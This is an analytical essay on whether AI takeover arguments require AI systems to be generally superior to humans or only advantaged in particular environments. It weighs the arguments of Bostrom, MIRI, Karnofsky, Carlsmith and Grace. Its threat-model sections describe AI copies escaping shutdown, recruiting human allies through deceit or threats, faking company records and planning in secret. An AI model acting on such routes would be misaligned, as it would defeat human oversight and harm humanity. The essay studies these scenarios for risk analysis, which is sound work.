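# General superiority and environment-relative advantage in AI takeover arguments

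## The question and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot get it back. Writers who take the possibility seriously usually argue that intelligence brings power, that AI systems may become far more intelligent than people, and that AI systems could therefore win a struggle for control. This argument leaves open what kind of advantage AI systems would need. They might need general superiority, which means being better than people in every setting that matters, or nearly every one. Or they might need only environment-relative advantage, which means being better in some settings while possibly being worse in others. Advantage may also always depend on where a contest takes place, in which case nobody can predict the winner from intelligence alone.

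With their safeguards off, OpenAI's models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

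That result doesn't show whether the same model could keep a power station running through a winter. Parts wear out, and someone has to fetch and fit replacements. Fortune (2026), in a February article on maintenance, points out that power grids depend on the constant work of electricians, utility crews and technicians. Fortune (2026), in an August article on hiring, put the American energy workforce at roughly 8.5 million people in 2024. The control room is also a problem, because a model may word its answer slightly differently each time. This does no harm in drafting a report, but Power Magazine warns that such variability is a risk in a process plant. It gives the example of an offshore field where pumps and compressors must restart in an exact order, and one wrong step can lose as much as a week's production.

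These two facts have opposite implications for takeover. A system that could enter any network might steal money, copy itself and hold utilities to ransom. But it would need electricity, and if it pushed aside the people who supply it without being able to do their jobs, it would eventually lose power. It might avoid this by paying, deceiving or threatening the technicians, or by waiting until robots could do the work, but skill at breaking into computers does not determine whether it would succeed. The question about superiority concerns only whether AI systems could win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats whether they would try, which is a matter of motive, separately as "propensity".

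### Environments, threats and control

An environment is a setting with its own rules, resources and opponents, in which an agent's actions succeed or fail. Markets and battlefields are environments, and so is a company network, where the rules are protocols and permissions, the resources are passwords and machines, and the opponents are the security staff. A small change to an environment can create a new one. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI's simulated network had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms. The same network would probably be harder to break into if competent staff were responding to them.

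The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower term, "deployment environment", for an AI system's use case together with the technical and institutional setting around it. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. The same model could underlie both, so at least some of what people call an AI system's power comes from where it is deployed.

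A threat model is an account of who could cause a harm, by what route and with what abilities. "An AI agent at a cloud company copies itself to rented servers, pays for them by fraud and stays ahead of the people hunting it" is at least the beginning of one, because it specifies environments (computer networks, payments, a pursuit), so a critic can ask how good the agent would have to be in each. "AI could outsmart us" is too vague to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the key gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

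Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. This excludes a coup that a general stages with the help of AI, since a human ends up in charge, and a world that has grown too complicated for people to steer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone can be enough. For example, if an AI attack wrecked the power grid and the payment system beyond repair, along with the attacker's own servers, humanity would lose control without anyone gaining it. The difference matters for general superiority because wrecking a grid presumably takes skill in fewer environments than running one.

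The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the circumstances. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The entry also suggests that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since the winner may also have to be safe from later attacks.

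The size of the necessary lead also depends on the rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that very advanced AI could give a decisive advantage over competitors who have only current systems, but might not give one over competitors whose AI is slightly behind. A rogue system would likewise face people with strong AI of their own, so comparing it with unaided humans would overstate its lead, provided the other systems stayed on the human side. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, writes that much AI policy thinking assumes that a sufficient lead in AI would let its owner disempower any opponent, and sets out to examine that assumption one pathway at a time. That approach seems right, because each pathway involves particular environments.

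Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A system that outdid the best specialists in physics, law, strategy and salesmanship would be a candidate, but a chess program would not, however well it plays. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also reports a stricter use of the word, in which the system surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. These definitions all require breadth, but only in cognitive ability, so a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could start out with no money, machinery or allies.

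Some people define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts giving this definition in conversation and being asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. The objection is a good one, because if intelligence means getting one's way, then "the more intelligent party wins" is true by definition and predicts nothing. The premise can predict the winner only if someone can measure intelligence before the contest is over.

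A capability profile is one attempt at such a measurement. It shows a system's scores on many kinds of task side by side instead of merging them into one number. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's network in every completed run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges (about 38%) in FrontierCyber, a set built on real systems. Although both results come from the same field, their average would not describe either one. A profile can also go out of date quickly. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 of the 226 challenges.

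### Four claims about superiority

The claim that AI will be "smarter than us" may mean any of four things. Let A(e) be how well AI systems do in environment e, and H(e) how well people do there, when both start on equal terms.

1. AI is better on average: across all environments, the mean of A(e) − H(e) is above zero. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, before listing gaps in the standard argument for AI risk, gives a version of that argument close to this claim, in which greater intelligence makes power and resources more available to AI systems "than to humans on average".
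2. AI is better in every environment: A(e) > H(e) for each e that matters. This is general superiority in its strict form. The looser form allows a few exceptions.
3. AI is better in a pivotal environment: A(p) > H(p) for some environment p in which winning would be enough for control, or without which control is impossible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith needs only something of this kind. In Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the dangerous systems outperform the best humans on "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world.
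4. AI is better enough to win from a weak starting position. Here equal terms no longer apply. AI systems own no land and command no soldiers, and they run on hardware that belongs to other parties. The claim is that their lead would outweigh all of that.

Strict superiority in every environment implies superiority on average, and also superiority in a pivotal environment if there is one. Neither of these implies superiority in every environment. For example, a system that is much better than people at software can be better on average even if it is slightly worse at everything else. The average also depends on how much weight each environment gets, and a programmer and a farmer might choose very different weights.

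None of this guarantees victory from a weak start. Suppose a town has one old bakery, and a newcomer opens a second. The newcomer is the better baker on average, and is also better at every part of the business. In particular, she is better at serving commuters before eight in the morning. That trade is pivotal, because the town can support only one bakery and whoever sells to the commuters will survive. She still goes out of business, because the other baker is her landlord, her savings last only ten weeks, and customers take most of a year to change where they buy their bread.

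A bigger lead could have saved her. If her croissants had drawn a queue down the street in the first week, she could have paid for a different building, and it would hardly have mattered that her rye bread was worse than her rival's. To win from behind, the weaker party needs a large enough lead in an environment it can reach, before the stronger party uses its position to end the contest. It does not need general superiority. In the AI case, the landlord corresponds to whoever can cut off the computers.

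An environment can also be pivotal because winning in it is necessary for lasting control, or because winning in it is sufficient. Control of the electricity supply is probably necessary, but it would not be enough to rule the world. Mass persuasion might be enough by itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, considers "super-persuasion" as an alternative to physical attack, cyberattack and economic advantage. It also asks what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage would require, and whether an AI project could aim for one specific strategic capability instead of building superintelligence first. That last question is about a human-led project, but if one capability is enough, an AI system's weaknesses in other areas would also offer little protection against a takeover by the system itself.

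### Why serious people give both answers

The case for general superiority begins with human beings, who dominate other animals in deserts, forests and the Arctic with much the same brain in each. *AI can win a conflict against us* extends the comparison to AI, arguing that people, although they are physically weaker, would defeat all the world's chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees banded together. On this view, listing environments where AI does badly is a mistake, because a good enough general learner would learn to handle them one by one.

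*Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a reply to the chimpanzee comparison that has some force. It suggests that humans may have been just intelligent enough to develop complex language, and that language produced their advantage. If so, humans have already crossed the threshold that mattered, and a further rise in intelligence need not produce a second advantage as large. The comparison cannot show whether the advantage came from greater intelligence or from language, because humans differ from chimpanzees in both.

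By contrast, superior powers have often lost wars on unfamiliar ground, where better weapons and more money did not help enough against an opponent who knew the country and could wait. Patel makes a related argument about politics, that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and points out that physicists do not run the world. Richard Trevithick died in poverty despite inventing the high-pressure steam engine, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel predicts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, without any single AI outthinking humanity, and does not conclude that AI is harmless.

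Expert opinion divides along similar lines. Amadori and colleagues sort it into three camps. Two of them expect superintelligence to be overwhelming and disagree mainly about whether anyone could control it. The paper quotes Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, who compare the only country with superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec empire. The third camp expects AI to replace much human labour without giving anyone the military technology to prevail over all others. The paper collects public statements but does not count how many experts hold each view, so it cannot show which camp is largest.

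In a reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argues that human geniuses depend on other people to carry out their plans, whereas thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI system could cooperate with each other and, in time, control machines directly. Trevithick, for example, needed investors. If AI systems could do without such help, the human talent for winning authority and trust would matter much less. As with the power station, how soon they could do so depends on who does the repairs and who owns the equipment.

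## What takeover arguments assume about intelligence

People who argue about AI takeover often leave premises unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker had left out. Guests who disagreed about existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future) disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, expects AI breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. One podcast's guests may not be typical, but an assumption about superiority could be among the premises about causes that speakers leave unstated.

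A premise may require AI systems to be superior on average, in every environment, in a pivotal environment, or by enough to win from a weak starting position. Some premises require no superiority.

### The comparison with other species

The shortest argument compares humans with other apes. According to the summary of the 2016 edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans might come to depend on machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls a similar argument the second species argument.

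1. People dominate other animals because human brains have abilities that other brains lack. (This is about the past, so it needs no AI superiority.)
2. AI systems will exceed people in general intelligence. (Needs general superiority, at least in thinking.)
3. Whoever has far more general intelligence ends up in control, wherever the contest happens. (Needs a lead large enough to win from a weak start.)

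Gorillas do not lose to people in every environment. A person who fights one bare-handed in a forest will lose. People control what happens to gorillas because they almost never have that fight, and instead clear the forest or fence it off. So the comparison allows for many environments in which the more intelligent party does worse, provided that party can choose where to compete. AI systems might not have that choice, since they start out on computers that belong to people.

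*Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Brains grew much more before humans appeared than between apes and humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, but Davis asks whether the right comparison is an elephant and a mouse. His objection shows that a gain in intelligence need not bring control, though it leaves open whether the next gain will be like the human one or like the earlier ones.

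In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar argue that species do not form a hierarchy. Species depend on each other in a web with no top or bottom, and biologists who talk about dominance usually mean relations between individuals of the same species. Less intelligent species have also destroyed more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, presumably including many that were more intelligent than plants. Richards and his colleagues also argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and networks.

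A published response accepts most of the biological claims but argues that, while gaps in intelligence between species were usually too small to outweigh other strengths, the gap between humans and other species over the past 100,000 years was large enough. A hungry lion will kill an unarmed person locked in a cage with it, but people have tools and can cage lions. AI systems need people to supply resources only while people run the mines, power stations and chip factories. Richards and co-authors concede that an AI might find humans superfluous if machines did all of that work.

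The response seems right that the dependence could end. But the lion's cage is an environment, so the example implies that the more intelligent side can lose in some environments. The example of the Devonian plants is not very reassuring, because if plants could wipe out more intelligent animals by changing the air, AI systems might do terrible damage without being more intelligent than anyone.

### One skill that supplies the others

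Bostrom has a second argument, which says more about how a machine would get from a computer to control of the world. It uses six "cognitive superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8* lists with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
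- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for making weapons and surveillance systems
- economic productivity, for earning the money that a takeover would cost

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. A machine would not have a superpower just because it could outsell the best salesperson alive.

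1. An AI system becomes the main force behind its own improvement. (Needs superiority in one pivotal environment, AI research.)
2. It uses that skill to gain the superpowers it lacks. (Needs transfer from AI research to everything else on the list.)
3. It plans in secret, pretends to be friendly, escapes if it has to, and then acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset. (Needs a lead large enough to win from a weak start.)

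Bostrom's machine begins as a specialist and becomes broadly superior through the second step, so his argument depends mostly on that step. The reading-group notes list as a research question whether designers could build agents that are good at predicting economies but not astronomical events, or whether self-improving agents would tend towards the same general intelligence. If abilities can easily be developed separately, a system that is good at AI research might make itself better at AI research and remain a poor negotiator. Some skills are also easier to practise than others. A system can easily practise attacking copies of a computer network many times, but it probably needs access to generals to learn what persuades them.

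AI research may not be the only pivotal environment. *Superintelligence 8* suggests that extreme social manipulation could recruit human AI researchers, and that hacking or business could raise the money to pay them. If so, success in any of these environments would lead to success in the rest. One reader doubts this about finance, and expects that the world would close the stock markets rather than tolerate a single trading system that started to win everything. Because people can close a market, a bigger victory there might be worth less.

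Bostrom also argues that modest abilities, even a few narrow strengths, could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. The argument assumes a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, internally coordinated and *without opponents*. It therefore concerns what an agent could do after winning, and doesn't show that a narrow AI could defeat humanity.

### A civilization that thinks faster

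Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades. MIRI's version of the argument about power has three steps.

1. Human ability is not a ceiling, and AI systems will pass it soon after they reach it, in economic, scientific and military matters alike. (Needs general superiority.)
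2. Such a system will develop technology far faster than humanity can. (Needs superiority in a pivotal environment, technology research.)
3. Better technology will decide the conflict, as it would if a modern army met an eleventh-century one. (Needs a lead large enough to win from a weak start.)

MIRI says such a system would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 192 years of thinking each week. Experiments would still take time, so MIRI doesn't claim that technology would advance 10,000 times faster. It expects the system to plan carefully and run few tests, as designers of space probes do, and to favour tiny machines and engineered microbes, which allow quicker experiments.

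The first step assumes general superiority, which MIRI includes in its definition of superintelligence, but the rest of the argument hardly depends on it. A system that excelled only at weapons research could win in the same way if it were good enough at getting its designs built. Daniel Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquistadors to make a related point about winning with a limited lead. MIRI also expects weaker systems to be worse than humans at some things and better at others, so pointing out that today's models are bad at something does not contradict MIRI's position.

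A better objection to takeover arguments is that AI may take years to go from uneven to superior ability. In Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. Chess took much longer. According to AI Impacts, programs played like human amateurs in the 1950s and reached world-champion level in 1997. If the transition takes even a few years in most environments, people will have near-human AI systems of their own during that time. This would make them harder to defeat, just as an eleventh-century army would be harder to defeat if it had used nearly modern weapons for a few years.

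### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) does not depend on superintelligence. He thinks AI systems no more capable than people could still win, because there could be so many of them.

1. Someone builds an AI system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely. (Needs equality, not superiority.)
2. The computers that trained it can run several hundred million copies for a year. (Needs numbers.)
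3. The copies coordinate against humanity. (Needs a shared aim.)
4. They obtain servers and property that people cannot shut down. (Needs success in a pivotal environment.)
5. They grow until they have more resources than people do. (Needs a collective lead large enough to win from a weak start.)

To calculate the number of copies, Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second.

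10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is a little over 300 million years of work by one copy, or a year of work by 300 million copies. That many copies would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, and Karnofsky thinks there might eventually be billions of them.

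Both inputs come from a loose reading of a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assume such a system arrives around 2036. The result depends only on the ratio between them. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, 30 million could run for the year. They would still outnumber the American armed forces more than ten to one, so the argument holds even with quite large errors in the inputs. It would fail if running a copy took nearly as much computing power as training the system, or if the owners used the hardware for something else.

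Coordination is a much bigger assumption, as Karnofsky openly says. He begins by supposing that, for some reason, people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. If they do, it doesn't help that many companies and governments have their own AI, because those systems would also be working against humanity. Without that assumption, the 300 million copies are workers with various employers. Copies of one model might easily agree on a plan, but models from rival companies would have less in common.

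The copies would also need somewhere safe to run, because people could switch off the main data centres. Karnofsky suggests that they could use deceit, threats or sincere promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers for them. They might also use a company's machines as a base and fake their records so that the company thought its AI systems were working on profitable projects.

This requires the copies to have ordinary competence at nearly all the work people do with a computer, but no copy has to be better than a person at anything. Extra copies also help more in some environments than in others. A hundred million extra programmers could probably find many security holes, but a hundred million extra biologists without laboratories would have to wait for the results of the same few experiments.

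### How the number of routes affects the incentive to try

An AI system's abilities also affect whether it has a reason to attempt a takeover. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk needs very powerful AI twice, once to show that a takeover would succeed and again to show that an AI system would attempt it. The classic case, as Carlsmith reconstructs it from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, goes like this:

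1. People will build AI systems that plan, and that care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. (Needs no superiority.)
2. Some of these systems could take over "very easily, with a very high probability of success", and in many different ways. (Needs something close to general superiority, and a lead large enough to win from a weak start.)
3. Most of them would get at least some benefit from being in control. (Needs no superiority.)
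4. If such a system objects to lying or killing, it will find a way to take over that avoids whatever it objects to. (Needs many routes, so many environments in which it can win.)
5. It need not worry about failure, because failure is so unlikely. (Needs an overwhelming lead.)

Carlsmith describes five things that bear on the decision: how content the system is with its best peaceful option, how much it wants the results of takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance of success and *S* the value of success to the system, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means. Let *F* be the value of a failed attempt, and *B* the value of the best peaceful option. If the system weighs expected outcomes, and prefers success to failure, an attempt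 is worthwhile only when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*, which means *p* > (*B* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*).

Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to check and recheck that it has. Suppose that it is already 99% sure, that control of the world would make it certain, and that a failed attempt would get the paperclip destroyed. Then *S* is 1, *F* is 0 and *B* is 0.99, and takeover is worth trying only if it is more than 99% likely to work. A machine with an overwhelming advantage everywhere would meet that threshold, but one that is merely very good at hacking probably would not.

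A system that could take over through persuasion, trade, biology or hacking can avoid any method it objects to and use another. If it could take over only by hacking data centres and lying to people, a fairly crude aversion to hacking and lying might be enough to stop it. Environment-relative advantage would therefore make takeover easier to prevent, even if takeover remained possible.

Readers commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* disagree about how attractive the peaceful option will look to AI systems. One expects them to place almost no value on it, because they will share almost none of people's values. In the formula, *B* then falls towards *F*, and even a small chance of success becomes worth taking. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI system could sell its work and buy what it wants lawfully, which raises *B*, while a violent attempt would meet resistance from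 everyone with something to lose, including other AI systems. He also sees no strong reason for all AI systems to unite, and expects any war for control to have people and machines on both sides. If so, the coordination that Karnofsky assumes would be missing. Another reader objects that a takeover needn't be violent or even illegal, since AI could design a new ideology that persuades people to submit. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence, would not require a decision to attack either.

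### Whether "smarter" means anything

Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has no single dimension. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Calculators and search engines already outperform people at some kinds of thinking, and Kelly expects many more such machines, each strange in its own way and none better than people at everything.

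The reply to Kelly is that superiority doesn't require a single scale. Someone can prefer a flat that is cheaper than another and nearer the station without combining price and location into one score. People and AI systems can likewise be compared one environment at a time. Bostrom's discussion of superpowers also doesn't rest on the single scale that Kelly attacks, because it starts from the point that AI systems might have very different sets of skills.

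Kelly also argues that trade-offs prevent any design from being best at everything, and that a general-purpose machine will lose to specialized ones. If that were a law, no single system could have strict general superiority. So far it looks more like a tendency, since the models that broke into AISI's simulated network were general-purpose. Kelly grants that machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, though no single machine does. A group of AI systems could be superior in the same collective way. A system that needed to win in only one pivotal environment could be entirely specialized for that environment.

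Kelly's remaining criticism is of "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No amount of thought about existing papers will cure cancer, because someone still has to run experiments to get the necessary data. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a machine invents a decisive weapon over a weekend. MIRI partly accepts it, as its remarks about space probes show, but disagrees about how many experiments a very good thinker would need. The number surely differs between fields, since breaking into software takes little besides software, while a new drug has to be tested in people.

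### Whether intelligence beats other advantages

Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' list of counterarguments, accepts that machines could become more intelligent than people but questions whether that would put them in charge. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and AI systems may lack all of these. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Among humans, people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

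Grace thinks people differ enough for comparisons between them to be informative, because in chess the gap between the best and worst human players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and a program that moves at random. But the income figures describe people who compete under the same laws, each for their own ends. They show that intelligence brings modest rewards in that environment, and are weaker evidence about a contest in which one side ignores the rules.

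Her point that human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation built up over many lifetimes is probably more important. A genius in the Stone Age may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. We should therefore not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to outdo a whole society alone.

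This is a strong argument against takeover by a single genius machine, but it does little to weaken Karnofsky's argument. He imagines three hundred million copies that share what they learn, which are much more like a society than like von Neumann. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She adds that the total amount of AI thinking matters. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could.

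Some tasks also leave little room for anyone to be better. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence might not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Grace calls this room for improvement "headroom". If a pivotal environment has little of it, even an enormous difference in intelligence would produce only a small lead. She also points out that corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things that no individual could, yet they have not ended human control. One reason may be that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or stop working.

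*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) replies that other writers have already filled most of these gaps, or that the gaps disappear if the argument changes slightly. One such change is to consider a series of increasingly capable systems instead of a single slightly superhuman one. If developers keep building more capable systems because they want harder things done, a later system might be able to take over even if the first could not. This is a good answer to the examples about IQ, but the capability needed for takeover will also rise as people's own AI improves. The revised argument works only if the attackers improve faster than the defenders, in an environment where the difference matters.

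### Which arguments assume general superiority

The species comparison and the classic case in Carlsmith's reconstruction depend on something close to general superiority. Without it, intelligence would not settle every contest, and the machine would not have an easy route around every objection. MIRI's argument assumes general superiority but could work with a weaker assumption. Critics are mistaken to say that Bostrom's superpowers argument and Karnofsky's argument also assume it. Bostrom's requires an AI that excels at one skill and can use it to gain others, while Karnofsky's requires a very large number of AI workers of ordinary ability that agree with each other.

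| Argument | Environments it needs | Strength of superiority it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other species | Nearly all, or a free choice of where to compete | General superiority in thinking, by a margin like that of humans over apes |
| Six superpowers | AI research first, then persuasion, hacking, business and the others | Superiority in one pivotal environment, which must then transfer until it outweighs the rest of civilization |
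| A civilization that thinks faster | Stated as all; in practice technology research and the means to build its designs | Stated as general; in practice a very large lead in technology |
| Human-level AI in large numbers | Most work done with a computer, plus servers safe from shutdown | None for each copy; a collective lead through numbers and coordination |
| Easy takeover by many routes | Many, so that no single objection or defence blocks every route | Close to general, and large enough to make failure very unlikely |

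## Measuring intelligence across all environments

Several takeover arguments depend on AI being "better in general", so it matters whether that phrase has an exact meaning. The best-known attempt to define it exactly is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed some 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this ability gives any agent, from a fly to a computer program, a single number.

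### The formula and its symbols

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent repeatedly acts on an environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward each time. Almost any test or game fits this pattern. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

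Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, again from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total.
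- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
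- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

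IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is complex enough to carry little weight in the measure. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, assigns higher initial probability to simpler ones, updates those probabilities on what it observes, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

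No computer can run AIXI, and none can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall on the scale. They point out that much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, and wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

The formula does help with the objection about Donald Trump that Patel faced, because it separates being intelligent from getting one's way in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time. The player wins each note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will be saying "yes" every time, but in this game the thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "no"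 and survive. Since the score covers all environments, an agent can be very intelligent and still lose in one of them. The claim that the more intelligent party wins is therefore no longer true by definition, and it may be false.

### Why the weights matter

Suppose there are only three environments. System A scores 0.9 at programming, 0.9 at trading and 0.1 at repairing machinery, while a human scores 0.6 at each. With equal weights, A is ahead:

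(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.63, against 0.60 for the human

If repairs get half the weight and the other two environments get a quarter each, A is behind:

(0.25 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.50, against 0.60 for the human

Neither A nor the human has changed. If repairs have weight *w* and the other two environments share the rest equally, A's average score is 0.9 − 0.8*w*, so A leads only when *w* is below 0.375. Even when A leads on average, it remains much worse than the human at repairs.

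In Legg and Hutter's formula, the ranking could reverse if the shortest description of the repair environment were one bit shorter than those of the other two, because repairs would then get twice the weight of each, or half of the total. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats their score as one of a large family of intelligence measures, in which any set of non-negative weights is allowed. If A had scored 0.7 at repairs, it would have ranked higher under all of them. The ranking therefore depends on the weights only when each side is better in at least one environment.

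Weighting environments by simplicity is a strange choice for anyone interested in takeover. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in the environments at or below 100 bits almost completely determines its score. If describing a national electricity grid took 1,000 bits, the grid could contribute at most about 1 part in 10³⁰¹ to the score, so an agent could be hopeless at running it with no noticeable effect on its score. An argument about control would need to weight each environment by how much it matters for control, and the theory provides no way to set those weights.

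### The no free lunch theorems

A family of mathematical results seems to rule out general superiority. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) studies algorithms that look for a good solution by trying possibilities one after another. It proves that any two of these algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, so none does better than random guessing. For example, if the goal is to find the highest point in a landscape, an algorithm that always walks downhill does as well as one that always walks uphill, averaged over all possible landscapes.

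For example, three closed boxes that each either contain gold or are empty have eight possible arrangements. If a searcher opens the first box and finds gold, four arrangements remain. Two of them have gold in the second box and two have gold in the third, so no rule for choosing the next box can be better than another. Finding gold in the first box doesn't change the odds for the others, because the average counts every arrangement equally.

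The standard reply is that this average is irrelevant because the real world has structure. Gold in one place really is a clue to gold nearby. Legg and Hutter give a version of this reply to a critic who had used the theorem against them, saying that it does not apply because their formula doesn't weight all environments equally. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a finite set of equally likely problems. All algorithms do equally well on average exactly when shuffling the values of the possible solutions always produces another problem in the set. They consider this unlikely for the kinds of problem met in practice. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of hills usually produces noise, not another map of hills.

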